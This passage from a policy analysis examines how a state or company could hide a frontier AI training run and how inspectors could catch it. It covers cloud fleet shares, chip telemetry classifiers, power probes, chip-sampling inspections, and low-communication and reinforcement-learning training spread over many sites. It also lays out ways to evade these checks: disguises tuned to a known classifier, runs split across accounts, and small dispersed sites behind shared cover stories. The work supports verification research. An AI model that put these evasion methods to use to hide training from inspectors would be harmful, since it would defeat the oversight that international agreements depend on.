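The trend may go much further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the same prospectus, thezvi interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems. Scher thinks most AI research currently needs both human experts and computing, but would need only computing once AI systems became good enough at it. At the highest p in the leak model, cutting a research team from 500 people to 50 would reduce the chance of exposure over three years from 29 per cent to about 4 per cent.

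Even if research were automated, an undeclared site would still need people to build the halls, replace faulty parts and decide what to train. Hidden use of a declared site needs no new builders or technicians, so automation helps it more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse prohibited tasks and report them. A sponsor could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

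Employees of AI companies dissented publicly in 2026, which suggests that some people with the necessary skills would object to a secret project. This is weak evidence of what they would do inside one, because revealing a state secret can lead to prison, while criticising a well-known company is usually legal. A careful sponsor would also avoid hiring known critics, which would lower both p and N.

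Recruitment can itself expose a secret project, because people who turn down a job may remember the offer. Scher guesses that an international ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, partly because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative. Refusals would then be common. If one in three of the researchers approached said yes, a sponsor that wanted 300 would have to approach 900, and the 600 who refused would have some reason to suspect that the project existed. Vague job offers would reveal less but might also attract fewer of the right people.

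## Training inside a large cloud or state fleet

A company or state that already has a large fleet of AI chips can train a secret model without constructing a building or ordering new parts. Whether the training stands out depends on how much of the fleet it uses and who can observe the work.

### The run as a share of the fleet

Epoch AI estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 145,000 H100s in the worked example would be 2.9 per cent of that. If Google normally kept its chips busy 80 per cent of the time, the extra job would raise utilisation to 83 per cent.

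China's stock is smaller, and its size is less certain. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. ChinaTalk published two broader estimates. One counts chips and access to Western clouds, and the other adds up the computing that China's AI work seems to require. They nearly agree, but the second relies heavily on guesswork, as its author admits.

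| Fleet or site | Size (H100e) | Share taken by 145,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all uses, end of 2025 | about 5 million | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's computing, mostly rented, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 8% |
| Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 1.12 million | 13% |
| The same, plus the median estimate of smuggled chips | 1.78 million | 8% |
| China, including rented Western computing (ChinaTalk) | 2.7–2.8 million | 5% |
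| Google's Omaha campus, September 2026 | 199,000 | 73% |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 | 179% |

A sponsor that could wait a year would need only 40,000 chips, which is 0.8 per cent of Google's fleet or 3.6 per cent of the chips Chinese companies own. A larger run of 10²⁷ FLOP would double every share in the table.

The fleets have also grown since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, enough for nearly 14 runs the size of the worked example.

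Concealment is harder than it looks from these company and national totals, because conventional training needs its chips on one fast network, so the run has to fit into a single site or a few neighbouring ones. A run that takes 3 per cent of Google's fleet would take almost three-quarters of the Omaha campus, and the staff there would have to move other work elsewhere. At the campus's projected size in 2028, the same run would take only 16 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia, China, that would need about six months to complete the run with all its chips.

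### What a cloud company can observe

A cloud company can learn a lot about a customer's computing job without reading the code or data. It has to know whom to bill and which machines to reserve, and its equipment measures traffic, activity and power. These records differ between pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and serving a finished model to users.

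| Record | Pretraining | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | One customer with a very large bill | Customers of every size |
| Chips reserved together | Tens of thousands on one fast network | Many small groups, often in several regions |
| Duration | Weeks or months, with short interruptions | Indefinite, with more chips active at busy times |
| Traffic between chips | Regular exchanges across the whole group | Mostly within small groups |
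| Traffic with the outside | Little once the data has arrived | A constant stream of requests and answers |
| Utilisation | High, with pauses on all chips at once | Rises and falls with demand |
| Power | Chips reach their peaks together | Chips reach their peaks at different times |

No single row is conclusive, but the rows together are harder to explain away. A front company can rent the chips, and a large scientific simulation can also occupy thousands of them for weeks.

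Training differs physically from answering users because it adds a backward pass. To answer a user, chips only pass data forward through the model. The backward pass works out how to adjust each number in the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

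Coordination between chips also affects how much power an operator has to provide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that training left about 3 per cent of power capacity spare, because the servers peaked together, while inference left about 21 per cent.

Number precision is a less reliable clue, as Scher and Thiergart note, because developers use 8-bit numbers to train large models as well as to serve them. A more direct test would check whether the model's weights keep changing in the chips' memory, since serving leaves them fixed. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2025 that such a test might take up to three years to develop.

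### Tests of automatic classification

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether software could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and activity. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then trained a classifier on labelled examples. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training.

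The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier to detect them. The classifier averaged 95.2 per cent accuracy on new disguises designed without studying it. For training spread over several chips, the detection rate was at least 99.6 per cent. The worst results, 43 to 87 per cent, came from new disguises based on knowledge of how an earlier classifier worked. An inspectorate would therefore need to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

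The largest machine in these tests had eight chips, so the results may not carry over to a cluster of 145,000. False alarms would matter more at that scale. If a million chips were serving users, a 3 per cent error rate would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them at any moment. A large pretraining run might still stand out, because the software should flag nearly every chip in one connected group for weeks.

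The categories also overlap. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a little more training, may need only a few chips for a few hours. Some systems keep learning while they serve users, and reinforcement learning generates so much text that it can resemble serving users.

Correctly identifying training may also be of little use at an AI company, where much of the training is legitimate. OpenAI used about half its computing for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Software could correctly label half of OpenAI's chips as training, but an inspector would still have to find out whether any of the runs broke a rule.

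### Why the government may not find out

A cloud company's records help a government only if the company recognises a training run in them and reports it. A customer can make this harder by dividing the run among several accounts or providers to stay below a reporting limit. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to assume that all of a cloud company's customers may be working for the same actor.

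If a customer splits a training run across accounts in one cloud, the accounts have to exchange data, and the operator can see the exchange. If the customer uses several clouds, each operator sees only its own part of the run and some traffic to an outside address. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that such splitting is detectable if every provider can recognise training on its own chips. Somebody would also have to combine the providers' reports across a large market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online post, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. The worked example would use 1.6 per cent of that rentable compute.

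Evidence of a training run can also be split among several companies. In a shared building, the landlord may supply power and cooling to tenants who own their chips. The landlord then knows the total load but not what jobs are running, while each tenant knows only about its own jobs. Rented chips can also be rented out again. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. The company that runs the machines may therefore not know who is using them, and the company that knows the customer may not have the readings from the chips.

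When the operator is also the developer, there is no outside supplier to report anything. Google rents out some of its chips, uses others for products such as search and advertising, and gives the rest to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's median estimate of DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.58 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The width of that interval is more than ten times the size of the run in the worked example. An observer with only public information could not notice an extra run of that size in Google's fleet, although some of Google's engineers would see it in their scheduling records.

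A state that owns a fleet, or controls the companies that do, can order its operators to keep quiet. Foreigners may know the site and its owner, as they do at Horinger, and still not know what the site is used for. To find out, a rival government would need a source inside the fleet or the host state's consent to inspections.

### Customer identification

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. Providers would have to keep records, identify customers who rent enough computing to develop frontier models, and report high-risk ones.

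The proposal depends on four things:

- The government has to set a computing threshold and keep revising it, so that it catches frontier developers without burdening everyone else.
- Cloud companies need clear rules on which records to keep and which customers to report.
- The government needs staff who can design the scheme with industry, run it and enforce it.
- Other countries have to adopt similar rules, or customers can rent elsewhere.

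Such a scheme would make it harder to split a training run among accounts if providers trace each account to its real owner and one office adds up their reports. A provider that checked only its own customers against the threshold could miss a run split across several clouds. Customer identification shows who rents the chips, but the provider would still need a classifier or an explanation from the customer to know what they are used for. The scheme would not cover a developer that owns its chips or a state that runs its own fleet.

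### Shavit's inspection scheme

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a scheme that covers chip owners as well as their customers. He modeled it on nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and inspectors have to establish which.

Under the scheme, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in that chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that owners could not omit any from the list they give inspectors.

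Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot with a transcript. The two sides would then repeat enough of the training in the transcript to confirm that it produces the snapshot. This could establish how much computing the run used and, unlike a power meter, whether its data included code for cyberattacks and how much reinforcement learning it involved.

Random sampling is powerful here. If a secret run used a fraction f of the chips and inspectors examined n of them, then:

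chance of picking at least one chip from the run = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The 100-day training run in the worked example uses 2.9 per cent of Google's fleet, so inspectors who examined 102 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. For the same chance of finding the year-long version, they would need to examine about 370. If only one in ten of the chips used in the run still held a readable trace, the number needed for the 100-day version would rise to about 1,030. A fleet of millions of chips therefore does little to hide a training run from inspectors who can examine a thousand chips of their choosing.

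The calculation depends on a complete list of chips and on logs that the owner can't alter. Shavit warned that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. The stock has since grown to tens of millions of H100e. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before the scheme began would be only 15 per cent of it after two years, but their owners could still use them. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could support more than 130 simultaneous runs the size of the worked example.

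Shavit also left technical problems open, including how to prove that a snapshot could only have come from the training run in the transcript. No one appears to have published a trial of the complete scheme on a large working cluster.

### Trials of independent sensors

Researchers have since tested parts of a different approach, in which the inspector measures the chips' electricity use directly. Direct measurement matters most when the operator owns the hardware, because the operator could send the inspector false readings. A cloud company can usually trust readings from its own chips. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need protected readings, a secure channel to the inspector and a guarantee that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

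For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He gave a detection program examples of the permitted work (inference and idling) and had it flag anything that looked different. With this method, an inspector doesn't need to anticipate every disguise.

The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, probes on 145,000 chips would produce about 16,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to measure the rate well. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at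 once.

The monitor's performance in the trial also depended heavily on the sample recordings. If they left out a permitted kind of work, the monitor could raise constant alarms, which at least made the mistake obvious. Training mixed into the recordings was more dangerous. Ninety seconds of training in about half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one of the disguises completely, without raising alarms on permitted work. An inspector would therefore have to control what the chips were doing during the recordings. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test disguises adjusted to defeat this particular monitor.

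Metering the whole site would take far less equipment. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, software that tracked the rhythm of training steps detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs.

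In small experiments, that disguise raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. If the increase were the same for a large model, the worked example would need 280,000 to 530,000 chips, or 6 to 11 per cent of Google's fleet.

However, in the simulation, one job used 90 per cent of the site's AI power. The training run in the worked example would take only about 13 per cent of Colossus 2, so the rhythm of its power draw could be much harder to pick out at the main meter. In a shared data centre, inspectors would probably need meters on individual halls or racks.

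### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The burden of monitoring depends heavily on the method. Rahman and Tajdari report that one system based on detailed software profiling adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to a job's running time, which would be far too much for a large cluster. The standard readings they used have no measurable effect on speed. Shavit proposes repeating part of a run. To repeat 1 per cent of the worked example, inspectors would need 1,450 H100s for 100 days, which would cost about $7 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is small compared with the cost of the run, but inspectors would have to pay it for every large run they checked this way.

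Cloud customers may object that monitoring exposes private work. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings contain no text, code or model weights, but they also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Electrical measurements can therefore reveal more than whether a chip is training, and a probe that takes 200,000 readings a second, like Kimpson's, could pose a similar risk. Inspectors could keep the raw recordings in a sealed device on site and release only the alarms, though the operator would have to trust the device.

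Shavit's scheme would not monitor personal computers, because he considers such monitoring unacceptable. This protects individuals, but the scheme would not cover training on consumer chips.

The objection about trade secrets is the hardest to answer, because a transcript contains what a developer wants to protect. Shavit proposes that developers first hand over hashes, short codes computed from the files, which let inspectors detect later changes without seeing the contents. But repeating part of the training requires a computer that holds the actual data and weights. A company might accept a secure machine on its own premises, supervised by its own government, but rival states would again have to find a computer that both trust.

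## Training spread over many smaller sites

Random sampling works on chips that inspectors know about. A sponsor with undeclared chips would have to hide the buildings that house them, and a single 245 MW site is difficult to conceal. Dividing the run among many smaller sites would make each one less conspicuous, but developers have good reasons for keeping their chips together.

### Why chips sit close together

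Chips exchange results at every training step, which makes a site's power draw swing and also keeps the chips in one place. In each exchange, groups of chips average their gradients, the adjustments they have calculated for the model's parameters. Each parameter has its own adjustment, so each exchange is about as large as the model itself. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second.

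Short, fast cables inside a data centre can carry that traffic, but an ordinary internet connection can't. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that a 10 Gbit/s business connection can send a model's gradients in under a second only if the model has at most 560 million parameters. Over home connections that upload at 60 Mbit/s, ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

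Suppose that a model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 200 GB in total, and that the sites have 10 Gbit/s connections:

exchange time = size of the model in bits / connection speed = 1.6 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 160 seconds

| Steps between exchanges | Computing time at 10 seconds a step | Exchange time | Added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 1,600% |
| 100 | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 16% |
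| 500 | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 3% |

A 100-day run would take more than four and a half years if the sites exchanged gradients after every step, but only about three extra days if they exchanged updates every 500 steps. The table counts one transfer of the model. A common way of averaging passes pieces of the model around a ring, and each of the N sites then sends 2(N − 1)/N times the model's size. For 20 sites that is 1.9 times as much, which raises the added time from 3 per cent to about 6 per cent.

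### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training lets separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely, so that they can sit far apart. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own portion of the training data.
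2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, using a standard training algorithm, the inner optimiser.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared starting weights. Every site begins the next round from the result.

With M sites, the last three steps are:

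average difference = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights)

next shared weights = outer optimiser(starting weights, average difference)

The outer optimiser has momentum, so each update moves partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This gives a much better model than simply averaging the sites' weights, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers.

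The method's weakness is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. After hundreds of separate steps, the sites' updates may point in different directions, and their average can improve the model less than a gradient calculated from all the data at once. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as the trade-off for communicating less.

Later versions reduce the traffic further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), the sites exchange one part of the model at a time to avoid a peak in traffic. They keep training while the data is in transit, and they send each number in the update with only four bits. The 2026 Google paper removes the need for all sites to keep the same pace. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to updates from sites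 that have processed more data, and sends back the result.

### Experiments so far

Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), once in the ordinary way and once with their method. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data, and their method exchanged 11, or 400 times less. The two models predicted text equally well. The model trained with their method scored slightly higher on two question-answering tests and about two points lower on a third. The main experiments used only two groups of chips, and the largest model trained had 4 billion parameters. The researchers only simulated the timing for a model with 100 billion parameters, and found that connections of 1 to 5 Gbit/s would keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time.

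The Google paper has the best evidence on distance. Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The run was about as fast as one in a single data centre, while ordinary training over the same connections was at least 10 to 20 times slower. Google notes that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. Separate tests measured quality, using eight groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters. The largest model scored 68.0 on text tasks, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on tasks involving images, against 56.2.

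Results are less consistent when there are more groups or longer gaps between exchanges. When Google went from 8 groups to 16 with a 2-billion-parameter model, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 33.6, though the text score hardly changed. Google expects larger models and longer training to reduce this loss. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports that with exchanges every 512 steps, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 5 to 7 per cent worse than in ordinary training. With exchanges every 128 steps, it was slightly worse for two groups and slightly better for four. Google also acknowledges a contrary result in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025), in which a version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training did.

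Start-ups have used these methods over the public internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The participants trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so communication took about 16 per cent of the run. Epoch AI judges from the developer's test results that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing. This suggests that any loss of quality was modest, although one comparison between models trained on different data can't measure it precisely.

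*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave during the run. Its own developers judge it broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, but a model of that size is well short of the frontier.

### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs spread over many smaller sites had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The largest active network it found, which was training the Covenant model, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. At that rate, training a model like Grok 4 would take more than 17 years.

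Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It uses two older networks to estimate how large such runs could get. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak speed that would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

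Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the limit. It estimates that sending smaller updates would have allowed INTELLECT-1's developers to train a model eight times as large, using 64 times as much compute. Better scheduling might have multiplied that compute by another four. Both changes would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one-thirtieth of Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI cautions that developers have not yet tried many of the techniques together or at scale.

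This analysis is only partly reassuring about covert projects. A state that already owned 145,000 chips would not face the chip shortage that holds back the start-ups, and it would not have to recruit volunteers. Its 20 professionally run sites, with good connections, would also be easier to coordinate than thousands of home computers. But its training run would be hundreds of times larger than any that Epoch AI found, and the method's effect on quality at that size is unknown.

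Spreading training over many sites might take more computing to reach the same quality. According to Epoch AI, going from one group of chips to eight affects quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that relationship holds for larger numbers, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a central run for the same result. Twenty sites would need 1.8 times as much, so the 100-day run in the worked example would take about 180 days. Google's newer results suggest that the loss of quality could be smaller.

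### Campuses that companies link openly

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes very large companies that train across several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Neither kind of training has to be secret. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans to connect large AI data centres in different regions. Companies spread training across sites mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity.

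Projects spread over many sites are usually easier to observe than a single site. Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The sites could exchange gradients after every step, so they would not need low-communication training. However, each connection would have to carry 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Even the smallest site would have 300 MW, more than the total in the worked example, and crews would need permits to lay cable across several states.

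A covert project would divide its chips among many sites to keep each one small. Low-communication training would help because it could work over ordinary commercial connections, without new cables between the sites. However, such traffic would not prove that a project was covert, since the methods have other uses. Google and Meta have studied them partly because they make it easier to reuse older chips and keep training when equipment fails.

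### What each small site would reveal

If the worked example is divided among 20 sites, each has about 7,250 H100s and needs just under 10 MW of IT power, around the size at which satellite searches begin to fail. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his AI research newsletter (*Import AI 398*) that distributed training methods undermine the assumption that governments can control AI development by monitoring large data centres. He imagines many scattered computers exchanging updates below the level that monitoring can detect.

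Dispersal weakens several signatures. If all 7,250 chips at a site paused together, the site's power draw would swing by at most about 5 MW, half the smallest swing that Dominion Energy traced in Virginia. The sites would also run their training steps independently, so their loads would not rise and fall together from second to second, and a utility looking for synchronised loads could miss them.

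The project would still need the same number of chips and about the same amount of electricity. Each site's order would be worth roughly $220 million to $290 million, which is unremarkable for a cloud company, but the total could still show up in a count of all the chips sold. The project could use more than one model of chip. Google mixed two types in one run, with the slowest groups of chips trailing the fastest by 18 per cent, and found no clear loss of quality compared with making the faster groups wait.

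Traffic between the sites would also leave new evidence of the training. If the sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, each site in the 100-billion-parameter example would send about 3 to 6 terabytes a day, depending on the averaging method. Encryption would hide the contents from an internet provider, but the provider could still record which addresses exchanged data, and how much. The traffic would average 0.3 to 0.6 Gbit/s, which is modest for a data centre, so the provider would probably need a reason to look. If investigators already suspected one site, its traffic could lead them to the others.

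### The chance of finding at least one site

If an observer has a probability p of finding each site during the project, and the discoveries are independent, then for N sites:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The values of p below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the true values. The last column assumes that the sponsor makes up for the lost quality by adding sites rather than training for longer. Under the extrapolation from Epoch AI's figure, each extra site slightly increases the penalty, and the total settles at about 41.

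| Chance of finding each site | At least one of 20 | At least one of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 56% |
| 5% | 64% | 88% |
| 10% | 88% | 99% |

An observer who would probably miss any particular site could therefore still have a good chance of finding at least one. Making the sites smaller helps the sponsor only if p, the chance of finding each site, falls fast enough. At 1 MW each, the worked example would need about 190 sites, and p would have to be about 0.2 per cent to keep the overall chance at 33 per cent. For satellite searches, p might well fall that far, since a 1 MW site can look like a hospital or a hotel. But with 190 groups of chips, by the same extrapolation, the run would need about 2.8 times as much computing.

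The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one sponsor would probably use similar buildings, suppliers and cover stories at many of the sites, and a shared disguise can protect them all. Suppose there is an even chance that the disguise works perfectly, and that p is 10 per cent if it doesn't. The average value of p is then 5 per cent, for which the table gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20 sites. The true chance is only 44 per cent, which is half the 88 per cent chance when p is 10 per cent.

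Shared suppliers and informants help the observer. If p is 2 per cent and there is also a 20 per cent chance that somebody who knows every address reveals them all, the chance of discovery rises from 33 to 47 per cent. How well dispersal hides a project therefore depends heavily on how much the sites have in common, which an outside observer would not know in advance.

Finding one site would not necessarily stop the run. Google designed its method so that training continues when a group of chips fails, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a version that handles failed connections better. A sponsor that lost one of 20 sites would still have 95 per cent of its chips. But each site in a DiLoCo run holds a complete copy of the model, so investigators who seized a site could examine nearly everything the project had trained so far. A thief or foreign spy who got into any site could also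 take that copy, so the sponsor would have to protect 20 sites instead of one.

### More accomplices

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, so they leave fewer traces. But duplicating security and maintenance across sites would probably require more people overall. Training on 7,250 chips would be unexpectedly interrupted about every seven hours at the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3. Technicians would not have to attend to every interruption, but a team travelling between 20 distant sites would struggle to keep up.

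Suppose, for illustration, that one large site needs 200 operators, while 20 small ones need 30 each. With 500 researchers in either case, the total would be 700 people for the single site and 1,100 for the 20 sites. If all of them knew the secret, Grimes's leak model, at its highest leak rate, would put the chance of public exposure over three years at 38 per cent for the single site and 51 per cent for the 20 sites. At its lowest rate, both figures would be around 1 per cent.

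Operators could give away a site's address even if they believed they were running an ordinary cloud service. Twenty sites would also involve more landlords, electricians and delivery drivers than one would. A single invoice listing several addresses could connect sites that otherwise looked unrelated.

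## Reinforcement learning and other inference-heavy training

Low-communication methods try to reduce how much chips need to communicate during pretraining. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Most of the chips used in this stage already need little communication with each other, because they only run the model, much as they would for a customer.

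### One cycle

A rollout is one attempt at a task. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide each cycle into four steps:

1. The generators, chips that run the current model, produce several rollouts for each task in a batch.
2. A grader scores every rollout. It can be a program that checks a mathematical answer or tests computer code, or it can be another AI model.
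3. The trainer, often a separate group of chips, uses the scores to update the model's weights.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators, which start on the next batch.

A common method compares each rollout with the others for the same task:

advantage = (rollout's score − average score for the task) / (standard deviation of those scores + a tiny constant)

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every rollout for a task gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task, even though the generators have still produced every rollout.

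In the simplest systems, the generators and the trainer take turns. Many newer systems run them at the same time, with the generators using weights that are a step or two out of date. A slow connection then matters less, because new weights can arrive while the generators are still working.

### Which part takes the most computing

Generating rollouts usually takes most of each training cycle. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements of 70, 85 and over 90 per cent, but in their own tests it took 49 per cent, or 58 per cent with longer answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a small project, reports 81 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and 87 per cent for one with 30 billion.

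Generation's share of FLOP can be much lower than its share of time. According to *SortedRL* (2026), the speed of generation depends mainly on how fast a chip fetches data from its memory, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. Training on a token also takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the trainer used every rollout once, generation would account for a quarter of the FLOP, even if it took 80 per cent of the time.

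The balance changes when the trainer discards many rollouts. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that rollouts in the project of that name took four to four and a half times as much computing as training. They expect the ratio to rise, because a model needs more attempts for each useful success on harder tasks.

A reinforcement learning run may need many more chip-hours than a pretraining run with the same total FLOP, so a treaty limit on FLOP would allow developers to use more hardware for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

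### Runs across distant sites

The INTELLECT-2 project trained a model with 32 billion parameters over two weeks in 2025. The trainer ran on one trusted cluster, while volunteers around the world ran the generators on various machines. In each cycle, the generators produced 16 rollouts for each of 256 tasks. Sending the full 62 GB of weights to all the generators took about 14 minutes, at roughly 0.6 Gbit/s. Enough checked rollouts for the next update were ready 22 to 29 minutes later. The trainer took about 22 minutes per update, so it was seldom idle.

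The project showed that the logistics work, but the model improved only slightly. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the starting model had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial run that year with a much larger model. Cursor, which makes programming tools, started with Kimi K2.5, an openly released model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The training job used AI chips in three regions, with generators in the United States and Europe. After further pretraining and reinforcement learning, the model's score on Cursor's own programming test rose from 36.0 to 61.3.

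After each update, Cursor's trainer uploaded only the changes to the model, a few gigabytes, to ordinary cloud storage. Each group of generators downloaded the changes from there, so the generators needed no direct connection to the trainer.

The changes take little data to send because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights only slightly. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, found that only about 1 to 3 per cent of the stored weights changed in one step, partly because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number. Sending only the changes cut the traffic for an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of 79. With models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and chips in up to four regions, their system came within 9 per cent of the speed of an ideal single data centre. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026)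 reports that traffic fell more than a hundredfold in a live run over the public internet.

Such savings would remove most of the internet traffic that might connect a covert project's sites. For the 100-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, a 79-fold reduction would shrink each update from 200 GB to about 2.5 GB. A site that received an update every half-hour would download about 120 GB a day, compared with the 3 to 6 terabytes each site would send in low-communication pretraining.

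### Which signatures weaken

Suppose a sponsor starts with an openly released model and spends half the chip time of the worked example on reinforcement learning. That would take 72,500 H100s for 100 days. If generation takes 80 per cent of the chip time, 58,000 chips would be used for generation and 14,500 for training. The training site would need about 19 MW of IT power, a tenth of the worked example's 190 MW. Twenty other sites could each hold 2,900 of the generation chips and draw less than 4 MW, well below the size at which satellite searches begin to fail.

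| Signature | Effect of moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Fast network | Weaker: the trainer needs one, but generators need it only within small groups |
| Synchronised power swings | Weaker: separate generators have no need to work in step |
| One large site | Weaker: only the trainer has to be in one place |
| Chips bought | Remains, although older chips can do some of the work |
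| Electricity and heat | The total remains, but more sites share it |
| Money | Remains |
| Staff | Remains, with more sites to operate |

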